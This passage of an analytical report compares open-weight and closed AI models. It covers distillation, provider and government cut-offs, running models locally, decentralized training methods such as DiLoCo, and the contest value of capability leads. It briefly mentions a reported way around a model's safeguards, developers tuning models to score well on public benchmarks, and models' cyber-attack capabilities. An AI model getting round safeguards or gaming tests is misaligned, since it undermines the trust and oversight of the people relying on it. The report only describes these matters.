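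Followers learn partly from published research. Interconnects traces one of the designs in Kimi K3 to work that academics published in late 2024, and Moonshot says its improvements made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as K2. Followers also benefit from knowing that something can be done. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Researchers who change jobs take what they know with them, as when OpenAI staff moved to the French developer Mistral.

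Leading developers read the same papers as their followers and can pay more for the best researchers, so Epoch AI doubts that shared knowledge alone could make up for a tenfold difference in computing power. Learning from each other's finished models favors followers more, because leaders have less to learn from followers' models.

### Distillation and how much it explains

In distillation, a developer trains one model on a stronger model's outputs. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to improve one of Alibaba's Qwen models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes this and similar projects, which Reuters found in a review of more than 300 Chinese documents. Distillation appeals to companies with few chips because they can pay for an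 expensive answer once and reuse it.

Epoch AI thinks distillation might let a follower get by with several times less computing, but probably not ten times less. Distillation works less well for very small models. After training on outputs from DeepSeek's R1, a model with 32 billion weights scored 73 percent on a mathematics competition where R1 scored 80 percent, but one with 1.5 billion weights scored only 29 percent. Copying answers also isn't enough to make a good agent, which needs a lot of training by trial and error. Consistent with this, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* attributes the model's improvement over K3 to much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task.

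In September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, gave distillation a much bigger role. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, partly through intermediaries that hid who was sending the queries. The agencies called this the "core" of the companies' strategy and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They also said Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

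Distillation is common and isn't illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors. AsiaOne reports that at talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments. The same month, China's commerce ministry said many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

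Even if the companies did everything the agencies describe, distillation may not account for most of their progress. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Lambert, writing in Interconnects before the accusation, thought distillation had contributed relatively little to K3.

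The dates support Lambert's view of K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and Moonshot unveiled K3 on 16 July, so Fable 5's answers could have helped with the final stages of training but hardly with the rest. Earlier American models could still have contributed. The agencies also say that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those models came out in August and September 2025. These problems with the dates don't refute the general accusation, but they are a reason to be careful with its details.

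Closed developers can make distillation harder by blocking suspicious accounts or selling their best models only to selected customers. A leader willing to give up some sales could leave open models far behind this way if they depend mainly on distillation, but would only slow them down if they depend mainly on their developers' own work. A developer that learns mostly from the leader's outputs is unlikely to overtake it, so distillation is more likely to limit what the leader can charge than to produce a new leader.

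### Equal scores, unequal use

An open model can match a closed one on benchmarks without customers wanting to switch. Cloutier and colleagues found that the open-weight Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their set of agent benchmarks, but they still preferred Fable 5 for their daily work. They thought Anthropic had built better products around its model, such as Claude Code. They also thought developers can raise their scores by training on tasks that closely resemble the public tests.

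Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* adds that a closed developer can design its model, tools and user interface to work together, while an open model must work with many other companies' software. Businesses that tried to build on open models mostly told Lambert that closed ones were still better. The price limit in the $10 example depends on how useful each model is to the customer, so closed developers can charge more than the benchmark scores suggest.

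People do use open models heavily. Cloutier and colleagues reported in August that Fireworks, a company that hosts them, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day. That was twice the volume OpenAI had handled at the end of March for businesses that connect their own software to its models. The OpenAI figure is nearly five months older and leaves out ChatGPT, so Fireworks had not necessarily overtaken OpenAI. Egypt Independent reports that closed models have a share of about 70 percent on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Most people who use Claude, a closed model, don't go through OpenRouter, so closed models' share of all use is probably higher.

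Open models can restrain prices without winning most of the market. If a closed developer charges every customer the same price, an increase that drives a fifth of them to open models may lose more money than it brings in. The developer can still charge a lot for work that only its newest model can do.

### Why companies give their weights away

Training these models is expensive, so the supply of open weights depends on companies that expect to gain something by releasing them. Lambert thinks most Chinese developers want to build the best models they can, much as OpenAI and Anthropic do, and published their weights because they needed users, attention and feedback, especially from Silicon Valley.

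Egypt Independent reports two other motives for Chinese companies to release open models. If the United States sanctioned a Chinese company, people could still use products built on its open models. Jenny Xiao, an investor at Leonis Capital, also said that Chinese consumers and businesses don't pay for software, so a developer gives up less by making its model free. *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, argues that permissive licences and low prices speed up the adoption of Chinese models abroad and help Chinese labs build on one another's work.

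Meta had a different reason, much like that of the companies that funded Linux. A free model that everyone improves would spare Meta from relying on a competitor's. In a 2024 essay, Mark Zuckerberg argued for open AI, citing privacy and the safety benefits of letting many people examine a model. But Lambert points out that this strategy is hard to sustain when taking part costs billions of dollars. Epoch AI lists Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026, as available only through Meta's own service, although the company said it planned to offer open versions eventually.

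Nvidia has a more durable reason to support open models, because people who build on them buy chips. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, by a Cornell professor who also works at Google DeepMind, suggests that Nvidia also benefits when many companies train and run models, since none of them is then strong enough to design its own chips (Artzi, 2026). If this is right, open weights can spread control over models while preserving Nvidia's position in chips.

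Companies can also change their minds about releasing weights. In spring 2026, Alibaba and Z.ai kept some of their new models closed because they needed revenue, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source*. Alibaba later kept its strongest Qwen model closed while giving away smaller ones (*Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*). After Kimi K3 appeared, Alibaba released the weights of a 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen model on 13 August, the same day that DeepSeek released the official version of its V4 Pro (Lv, 2026, *China's AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals*).

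If nobody released a better open model after K3.1 Pro, existing copies would still work, but the 93-day lag would grow to 458 days by December 2027. Customers could still refuse to pay high prices for old abilities, but they would have no open alternative for abilities that closed models had gained in the meantime. For those, they would have to rely on competition among the closed developers.

### Depending on a few Chinese developers

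The best open models come mostly from a handful of Chinese companies, which some people see as another form of concentration. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* reports that Singapore's national AI programme is building its main model on Alibaba's Qwen. Alibaba decides what goes into the next Qwen, how well it handles Southeast Asian languages, and whether to publish it.

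Singapore still has more control than a customer of a closed model, since it can modify its copy and keep it if Alibaba stops publishing. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* also describes a varied group of Chinese developers, so Singapore could base its next model on another company's weights.

But all these developers answer to the same government, which could stop them all at once. In July 2026, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported that officials had discussed restrictions with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models* (2026) reported that the discussions covered both open and closed models, but that any limits might apply only to future models and might never take effect.

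Xi Jinping endorsed open source later that month, but Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, doesn't think this settled the matter, because Xi's next point in the same speech was the need to keep AI secure and controllable. Webster thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance openness with control. Countries and companies that use Chinese open models can keep the ones they have, but a single decision in Beijing could therefore cut off most of the best new ones.

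Until recently, Chinese open models had no close substitute. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, partly changed that, since by Raschka's measure it is only 84 days behind K3.1 Pro. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their models and Amazon continued, open models would at first fall roughly three months further behind the frontier. Their users would then depend heavily on Amazon, a hyperscaler with its own reasons to stop.

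## Can AI be run and trained outside large data centres?

Most people who use AI, including open-weight models, send their requests to someone else's data centre. The company running the model can withdraw it, change it, raise its price, refuse customers from some countries or keep what users type. People who run a model on their own machines avoid these risks. If they could also train models together over the internet, they wouldn't have to wait for companies such as Alibaba or Amazon to release new ones.

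### What providers have done with their control

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. After an outcry, it restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days, then withdrew it again in February 2026. In June 2025, Google doubled the price of sending text to its Gemini 2.5 Flash model, from 15 to 30 cents per million tokens, when the model left its trial stage. The same month, the coding tool Windsurf lost most of its direct access to Claude models with less than a week's notice, while the press was reporting that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf.

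In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they operated. That autumn it also began training on consumers' conversations unless they opted out. If they don't opt out, it now keeps their conversations for up to five years instead of 30 days.

Providers can also use this control against powerful customers. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli military, after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's computers. Although many people welcomed the decision, it was still up to a single company.

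A government order caused the largest cut-off so far. On 12 June 2026, three days after Claude Fable 5 came out, the United States ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using it or the related Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the country, even Anthropic's own employees, so the company disabled both models for every customer. The government's letter gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but said the demonstration it reviewed had found only minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find.

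Customers waited 19 days for the service to be restored. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the restrictions could return if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch". RANE (2026) reports that Fable 5 would now fall back to the older Opus 4.8 for some routine tasks, including coding and debugging.

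The law firm Steptoe concluded that nothing critical should depend on a single model. A company that followed this advice would have coped well in June, since Anthropic's other models and its competitors' stayed online. But a second American supplier is less help when the American government restricts access to models. The same month, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

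A government can forbid people to use a model they have already downloaded, but it would have to find every copy to stop them. This difficulty also protects criminals. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

### How much memory a model needs

A computer has to hold a model's weights in fast memory to run it at a useful speed. The memory they take up, in bytes, is

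number of weights × bits per weight / 8.

Developers often train with 16 bits per weight. Rounding each weight to 4 bits, a form of compression called quantization, cuts the memory by three-quarters and usually costs only a little quality. At 4 bits,

- a model with 3 trillion weights needs 1.5 terabytes
- a graphics card with 32 gigabytes holds at most 64 billion weights

The largest model a gaming card can run in practice is smaller than the card's memory alone would suggest, because the model also needs memory to keep track of the conversation. Longterm Wiki, which reproduces Epoch AI's analysis of consumer hardware, gives a limit of 40 billion weights for Nvidia's RTX 5090, which has 32 gigabytes of memory.

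At 4 bits each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights should take up 1.4 terabytes. The copy that Hyperstack, a cloud company, downloaded took up 1.56 terabytes because some parts need more room. Someone would need 49 gaming cards just to hold it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips, according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here*, but a user's report, *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, describes running K3 on two servers with a total of 16 Nvidia data-centre chips.

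K3 is a "mixture of experts", a model divided into many small specialist parts. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) notes that it selects 16 of 896 experts at a time, so only 104 billion weights are active for each token. This saves a lot of calculation but hardly any memory, because the next token may need different experts. A user could keep the weights on a disk and load only the active ones for each token, which come to about 52 gigabytes. A fast drive that reads 7 gigabytes a second would take more than seven seconds per token, or about an hour for a 500-token answer. Keeping the most-used experts in memory would speed this up somewhat.

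Data centres also use memory more efficiently. When a model writes text, the chips running it spend much of their time fetching its weights from memory. A data centre can serve many customers with each fetch, while a home computer serves only one person and sits idle overnight.

Renting a few data-centre chips is an option between using a laptop and relying on a hyperscaler. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, renting 16 chips all year would cost about $420,000. That is far too expensive for a household, but a university or a city could afford it, and a thousand people sharing the chips would pay about $420 each. The chips' owner could still end the lease, but the renters could take their copy of the model to another owner.

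### How far home models trail the frontier

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run models as good as the best in the world 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0, which has 32 billion weights, scored 74 percent on a set of difficult science questions in July 2025. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75 percent in December 2024.

Epoch AI warns that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks. These comparisons also relied mainly on exam questions and ratings of chatbots' answers, so they provide little evidence about agents that work for hours.

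*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) follows a more expensive machine, the MacBook Pro with 128 gigabytes of memory. Between May 2024 and May 2026, the best score of any open model that fit on it rose from 10 to 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, although the laptop's maximum memory didn't change. The article calls this a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months, which overstates the result, because a model scoring 40 on the index isn't necessarily twice as intelligent as one scoring 20.

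OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, the best choice for a top laptop in October 2025, takes up 63 gigabytes and scores 33. Qwen3.6 27B, released about six months later in April 2026, scores 46 and takes up only 15 gigabytes, which is small enough to fit on a gaming card.

The model that scored 47, DeepSeek V4 Flash, has 284 billion weights and would need 142 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight. An independent programmer known as antirez shrank it to 80.8 gigabytes by storing most of its experts at about 2 bits and the more sensitive parts at 8. But the published scores come from uncompressed versions. Compression to 4 bits typically lowers scores by 1 to 3 points, and this mixed scheme lowers them slightly more.

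Long jobs are harder to run on a laptop. After about 10,000 tokens, generation slows by 30 to 50 percent, and the record of the conversation takes up more and more memory. A coding agent can easily read that many tokens before it changes any code. Models run at home are therefore more useful for private questions, drafts and summaries than for the agent work that brings in much of the revenue from closed models.

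The price of memory matters too, and the growth of AI data centres has made memory scarce. In December 2025 Micron, one of the three largest makers of memory chips, said it would close its consumer brand, Crucial, to concentrate on larger customers such as data centres. Raspberry Pi, which makes small, cheap computers, raised the price of its 16-gigabyte model from $120 to $145 that month and to $205 in February 2026, citing the cost of memory.

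A shortage like this affects local AI more than ordinary computing. If the price of memory rises by $6 a gigabyte, an 8-gigabyte phone that connects to a chatbot costs $48 more to make, while a 128-gigabyte laptop costs $768 more. Data centres also pay more for memory, but they spread the cost over many users.

### Why training over the internet is slow

People who run their own copies of a model still depend on whoever trains the next one. In ordinary training, thousands of chips in one building each work through part of a batch of text, then combine their changes to the weights before starting the next batch. They have to do this several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms*, which argues for technology that Pluralis sells, estimates that internet connections carry 100 to 1,000 times less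 data per second than those inside a data centre.

A model with 10 billion weights produces an update of 20 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. Sending it at 100 megabits a second takes

20 × 8 × 1,000 / 100 = 1,600 seconds,

or about 27 minutes. If each batch takes 10 seconds to process, the computers would spend more than 99 percent of their time waiting. The problem gets worse with size. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model like DeepSeek V3, with 671 billion weights, would take 5,000 years this way over typical home connections.

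### How DiLoCo works

In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, which lets each site work alone for hundreds of batches between exchanges. It repeats four steps:

1. Every site starts with the same weights, θ, and its own share of the training text.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for, say, 500 batches. Site i ends up with weights θᵢ.
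3. Each site sends the others its total change, Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ. The average of these changes is Δ.
4. Every site applies the same update to θ, using Δ and a running total of past changes, m, called momentum.

The update in the last step, with the settings Douillard and colleagues chose, is

m ← 0.9m + Δ

θ ← θ − 0.7(Δ + 0.9m)

For example, suppose a weight starts at 1.00. One site lowers it to 0.90 and another to 0.96, so the changes are 0.10 and 0.04 and their average is 0.07. In the first round m is also 0.07, and the new weight is 1.00 − 0.7(0.07 + 0.063), or about 0.907. This is lower than the plain average of 0.93 because both sites lowered the weight and momentum moves it further in that direction. If one site had raised the weight and the other had lowered it, their changes would have largely cancelled out.

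If the sites run 500 batches of 10 seconds each between exchanges, they compute for 83 minutes and communicate for 27, so they spend about 76 percent of the time computing instead of less than 1 percent. Sending each change at 4 bits instead of 16 shortens the exchange to less than 7 minutes. Later versions also send only the largest changes and save the rest for another round, or send one part of the model while the sites continue computing on the others.

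However, the copies drift apart while the sites work alone, and averaging them loses some of the progress. Epoch AI cites later research in which going from one site to eight was as wasteful as cutting the computing by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase in sites wasted the same proportion, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computing as a single data centre to reach the same result. This estimate extends the trend far beyond what was tested.

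DiLoCo also requires each site to hold the whole model, and training a model takes several times more memory than running it. The typical participant is therefore someone with a server full of data-centre chips rather than a gamer. Pluralis instead splits the model's layers between machines, so each machine holds only a piece and passes its results to the next. Doubling the model's width doubles the data that machines must pass on but quadruples the calculation, so communication takes up a smaller share of the time for larger models. Pluralis has trained a model with 8 billion weights this way, and one with 7.5 billion on volunteers' machines.

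### The record so far

Several companies have trained well-known models partly or wholly over the internet, but one model in the best-known series came from an ordinary cluster.

| Model | Developer | Date | Weights | Work done over the internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect | November 2024 | 10 billion | All training |
| INTELLECT-2 | Prime Intellect | May 2025 | 32 billion | Reinforcement learning on Alibaba's QwQ-32B |
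| Consilience | Nous Research | Began May 2025 | 40 billion | Initial training |
| INTELLECT-3 | Prime Intellect | November 2025 | 106 billion | None |
| Hermes 4.3 | Nous Research | December 2025 | 36 billion | Later training of a ByteDance model |
| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI | March 2026 | 72 billion | Initial training |

INTELLECT-1 used DiLoCo with exchanges every 100 batches. About 30 contributors on three continents supplied the computing. Their machines worked alone for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent 7 minutes exchanging changes. A common rule of thumb puts the calculations needed for training at six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. INTELLECT-1 learned from a trillion tokens, which gives

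6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²².

Epoch AI estimates that it was about as capable as one of Alibaba's small coding models, which had only 1.5 billion weights but took a similar amount of computing to train. This suggests that training over the internet wasted little computing, though this is one comparison between models with different purposes.

INTELLECT-2 used machines connected over the internet to generate attempts at problems, which is much of the work in reinforcement learning. This work is better suited to the internet because each machine can use a copy of the model that is a few updates old and only has to send back text. More than 800 machines took part, and generating the attempts took about four times as much computing as updating the weights. The finished model was only slightly better than QwQ-32B, the model it started from.

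Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3, the most capable of the three, on a single cluster of 512 data-centre chips, starting from a model by Z.ai. Its success therefore doesn't show that training over the internet works at that size, although Epoch AI thinks it could lead to larger decentralized runs.

Nous Research trained Consilience and Hermes 4.3 on Psyche, its network that pools computers and coordinates them through the Solana blockchain. It also trained a version of Hermes 4.3 in the ordinary way, and reported that the Psyche version did better. This result is encouraging, but ByteDance had already done the most expensive part of Hermes 4.3's training.

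Covenant AI, which runs a training network called Templar, went furthest in training a model from scratch. It trained Covenant-72B on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which by the same rule took nearly 5 × 10²³ calculations, eight times as many as INTELLECT-1. The achievement is that strangers who could join or leave at will trained a model of this size together. Its test results were close to those of Llama 2 70B, which Meta had released nearly three years earlier, in 2023.

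### Could volunteers catch up?

By the end of 2025, the largest training runs conducted over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computing used to train frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. Templar, the largest such network Epoch AI found, had about a three-hundredth of the computing power of a leading data centre.

But these runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year, and a thousandfold gap would close in about five years. Epoch AI estimates five and a half, but doubts that the growth can last that long, because the projects would have to attract far more computers than they have now.

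Epoch AI compares decentralized training networks with two earlier networks. Folding@home, whose volunteers simulate proteins for medical research, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ calculations a second at its peak. In 100 days, a network of that size could train a model using about as much computing as GPT-4's training took. The Bitcoin network's equipment is worth about $30 billion, enough to pay for an AI data centre that could train a frontier model of 2025. From these examples, Epoch AI estimates that decentralized networks could grow to between 30 and 3,000 times their present size.

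How large a distributed training network could get depends on how much it pays contributors. Folding@home peaked in 2020, when people wanted to help against Covid-19, and few would feel the same about a language model. Bitcoin pays its miners, and a training network that paid as well would probably attract large professional operators too. It would also have to compete with frontier developers, whose data centres do the same work more efficiently.

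Idle chips are the more promising source of computing power. By Epoch AI's count, the largest data centre held less than 2 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. Some of the chips elsewhere may sit unused for long periods, and their owners might rent them out cheaply. But most of them belong to hyperscalers, which can usually find paying customers.

Volunteers could keep producing open models that trail the frontier, as Epoch AI expects. If Chinese and American companies stopped publishing their weights, such models would be a slow but useful fallback. Their training would also be hard to regulate, since most proposals for overseeing AI training rely on finding large data centres.

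### Who controls a decentralized network?

The same methods can also help the largest companies. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes hyperscalers that spread one training run over several of their own sites from communities that train together over the internet. Hyperscalers have reason to spread out because it's hard to find enough electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a company could split a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though it expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first. One company would still decide what to train and who could use the model.

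A community network also needs somebody to choose the model, the data and the rules. The start-up Prime Intellect, whose investors include Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, made those choices for the INTELLECT models. Nous Research raised $50 million in 2025 in a round led by Paradigm, which invests mainly in crypto. Contributing a server to one of these projects doesn't by itself give someone a vote on what to train next.

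Bittensor, the blockchain on which Covenant AI built Templar, is meant to replace the company with a market. It pays participants in its own coin, TAO, and divides them into "subnets" with different jobs. In Templar's subnet, contributors called miners submit changes to the model. Validators test whether each change makes the model better at predicting text, and their scores determine how the subnet distributes its coins. Each validator's scores are weighted by the number of coins that it and its backers have locked up. The subnet's owner writes the scoring rules and receives 18 percent of the subnet's coins.

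Wealthy holders therefore have more say, as in many other crypto projects. Elizabeth Lui and Jiahao Sun studied 64 of Bittensor's subnets in 2025 and found that both locked-up coins and rewards were heavily concentrated. Rewards also depended much more on how many coins a participant had than on the quality of its work. Templar's test is harder to manipulate than most, because anyone with the model and the text can repeat it.

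Control of the ledger is even more centralized. In July 2024, the Opentensor Foundation ran the computers that add new blocks, and it stopped all transactions on the network after thieves stole about $8 million worth of TAO. The halt probably saved some users' money, but nobody could have done the same to Bitcoin.

Whoever has that kind of control can cut off payments to a training project and so stop it from training its next model. They can't take back Covenant-72B, because its weights are public. But few people could run it at home, because at 4 bits it takes up 36 gigabytes of memory, slightly more than the best gaming card has.

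## Does power go to whoever leads or to everyone with good enough AI?

People who run their own models usually have to use ones that are several months behind the best. For many jobs this hardly matters. A mechanic who asks why an engine misfires needs the name of the faulty part, and a better model would give the same one. Two friends who buy a boat together need a contract that covers repairs, insurance and what happens if one of them moves away. In threshold uses like these, further improvement adds very little once a model is good enough.

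In a contest, a model has to be better than the other side's. Trading, litigation, cyber conflict and races to make a discovery are all contests, and a tiny lead in them can be worth a lot. In 2010 the company Spread Networks spent about $300 million on a straighter cable between Chicago and New York, which cut a signal's round trip from 16 to 13 milliseconds. Three milliseconds make no difference to someone sending an email, but traders paid to use the cable because the first order to arrive gets the best price.

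Suppose a new model would save the mechanic $1,000 a month, and a free equivalent arrives three months later. Waiting for it costs the mechanic $3,000 once, but a trader who stays three months behind may lose money every day.

Whether good enough AI suffices for a task can depend on how many people have it. A well-written job application stands out when few applicants can produce one, but once they all can, the employer looks for the best.

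### What a lag is worth

If capability grows at a constant rate g and the follower trails by a time T, the leader's capability divided by the follower's is

e^(gT).

With capability doubling every three months, the leader is ahead by a factor of

- three-month lag: 2
- six-month lag: 4
- one-year lag: 16

The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's doesn't shrink as both improve. A follower that stays three months behind reaches every threshold three months late, but in a contest it always faces an opponent twice as capable.

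How often the better side wins depends on how much capability matters compared with luck, the facts of the case and everything else. Economists often use a formula from Gordon Tullock, in which the follower's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + r^k),

where r is the leader's advantage and k measures how decisive that advantage is. If k is 1, a follower facing an advantage of 2 wins one contest in three, and a follower facing an advantage of 16 wins one in 17. If k is 3, an advantage of 2 already cuts the follower's chance to one in nine. If k is only 0.25, as it might be in a lawsuit where the documents leave little room for argument, even a follower facing an advantage of 16 wins a third of the time.

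### How fast is capability growing?

The best evidence for a three-month doubling comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tested models on eight AI research problems, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. The coding agent was the same in every run, and each run had up to 40 hours on a single data-centre chip. At least two human experts attempted each problem under the same conditions, and the best human attempt set the standard.

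Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it could reach the same score with less than half the computing time. Among leading models, this efficiency had doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

A laboratory whose model is three months newer could therefore reach a given result in about half the time. But the doubling time could be anywhere from 1.7 to 5.0 months. If it is 5.0 months, a laboratory whose model is a year older would take about 5 times as long to reach the same result, and if it is 1.7 months, more than 130 times as long.

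The quality of the final results, regardless of how quickly a model reached them, doubled only every 14.6 months. At that rate, a leader's results are 1.15 times as good as those of a follower three months behind, and 1.8 times as good as those of a follower a year behind. Given the full 40 hours, a follower three months behind gets nearly as far as the leader, but it may reach any particular result much later. The delay is a serious handicap if only the first to finish gets the patent, but a minor one otherwise.

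TasteVal covers only part of research. It gave models problems that someone else had chosen, each with a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested roughly halved, though four problems are too few to be sure of the drop. None of the 540 final submissions they classified contained a component new to the published literature. The test also used one chip at a time, while leading developers use many thousands. It doesn't measure how well a model trades shares or argues in court.

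Progress in coding seems to be about as fast. *METR Time Horizons* measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they take people. Among recent models this length doubled about every 3.5 months. At that rate, a model one year ahead can complete tasks about 11 times as long, but it isn't necessarily 11 times as good at beating an opponent.

### When growth speeds up

The ratio e^(gT) stays constant only if the growth rate does. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that if growth keeps accelerating, a fixed lead in time becomes a larger and larger lead in capability or wealth, even if the follower takes exactly the same path. In their toy example, an economy's size at time t is e^(t²), and the leader is one unit of time ahead. The leader's advantage is then

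e^((t + 1)² − t²) = e^(2t + 1),

which is about 20 at t = 1 and about 150 at t = 2. Similarly, if the doubling time of AI capability fell from three months to one, a three-month lag would grow from a factor of 2 to a factor of 8.

Growth might accelerate if AI takes over AI research, the feedback loop that Korinek and Vipra also worried about. MacAskill and Moorhouse think there is a roughly even chance that this would make software improve faster and faster without more chips. That requires each doubling of research effort to at least double the software's performance, and most inventions fall far short of this. For example, the photocopier presumably helped Xerox's engineers design the next photocopier, but the effect soon faded.

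Even a successful loop must eventually slow down as software approaches its limits, and a follower on the same path would then catch up. To stay ahead, the leader has to turn its temporary advantage into a lasting one. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that it could buy up scarce minerals and sites for power plants, file huge numbers of patents, or influence regulations in its favour. A rival that later built an equally good model would still have to buy its minerals from the leader.

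The argument assumes that the follower's lag stays the same length, which distillation or a leader's secrecy could change.

### Why inventing first may matter less

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, as summarized by the bank UBS, draws on three industrial revolutions to argue that countries gain more power by spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, through their whole economy than by inventing it first. In the second industrial revolution, Germany had the best chemical industry, but in Ding's account the United States gained more by training many ordinary mechanical engineers, who could put new machines to use in every kind of factory. (Roughly) Daily's *Technology doesn’t force us… it merely opens the door* gives the more recent example of Japan, which led the world in semiconductors and consumer electronics in the 1980s but didn't overtake the United States.

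A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could apply to AI. If one country has a model that makes its users 20 percent more productive, but only a tenth of its workers use it, output rises by 2 percent. If another country has an older model that makes its users 15 percent more productive, and half of its workers use it, output rises by 7.5 percent.

Adoption is usually slow. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on joint work with Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan distinguishes between inventing a method, building products on it, early adoption, and the longer period in which people and organizations adapt. Narayanan told O'Reilly that companies were still early in the product stage, because people expect software to do the same thing every time and language models often don't. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan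 and Kapoor add that companies also have to reorganize their work and deal with regulation. If a hospital needs three years to approve a diagnostic system and train its staff, starting with a model that is three months newer won't make much difference.

This argument is strong for threshold uses, and national productivity is largely the sum of millions of them. It is weaker for contests, because the organizations that compete hardest can often adopt a new model quickly. A criminal hacker doesn't need a regulator's approval, and an AI developer can use a new model for its own research before anyone else has it.

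Diffusion can also increase one party's power over others. The United States spread new technology widely at home and became the world's dominant country. The journalist Thompson points out that Narayanan and Kapoor allow for something similar among companies, since they consider it normal for a new technology to create monopolies and winner-take-all markets.

### What the Mythos restriction achieved

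Anthropic treated cyber conflict as a contest when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It judged the model too good at hacking for general release and gave it only to selected organizations so they could secure their software first. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes this programme, Project Glasswing, as limiting access to a few major technology companies.

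Anthropic led in cyber capabilities, but by less than it first appeared. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which tested whether a model could turn a known flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, so Mythos Preview's lead over its nearest competitor was closer to four months. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks.

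It is less clear that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Across 21 large organizations, the number of serious flaws reported was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, so more searching may explain part of the increase. In curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The start-up AISLE says that some small open models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview.

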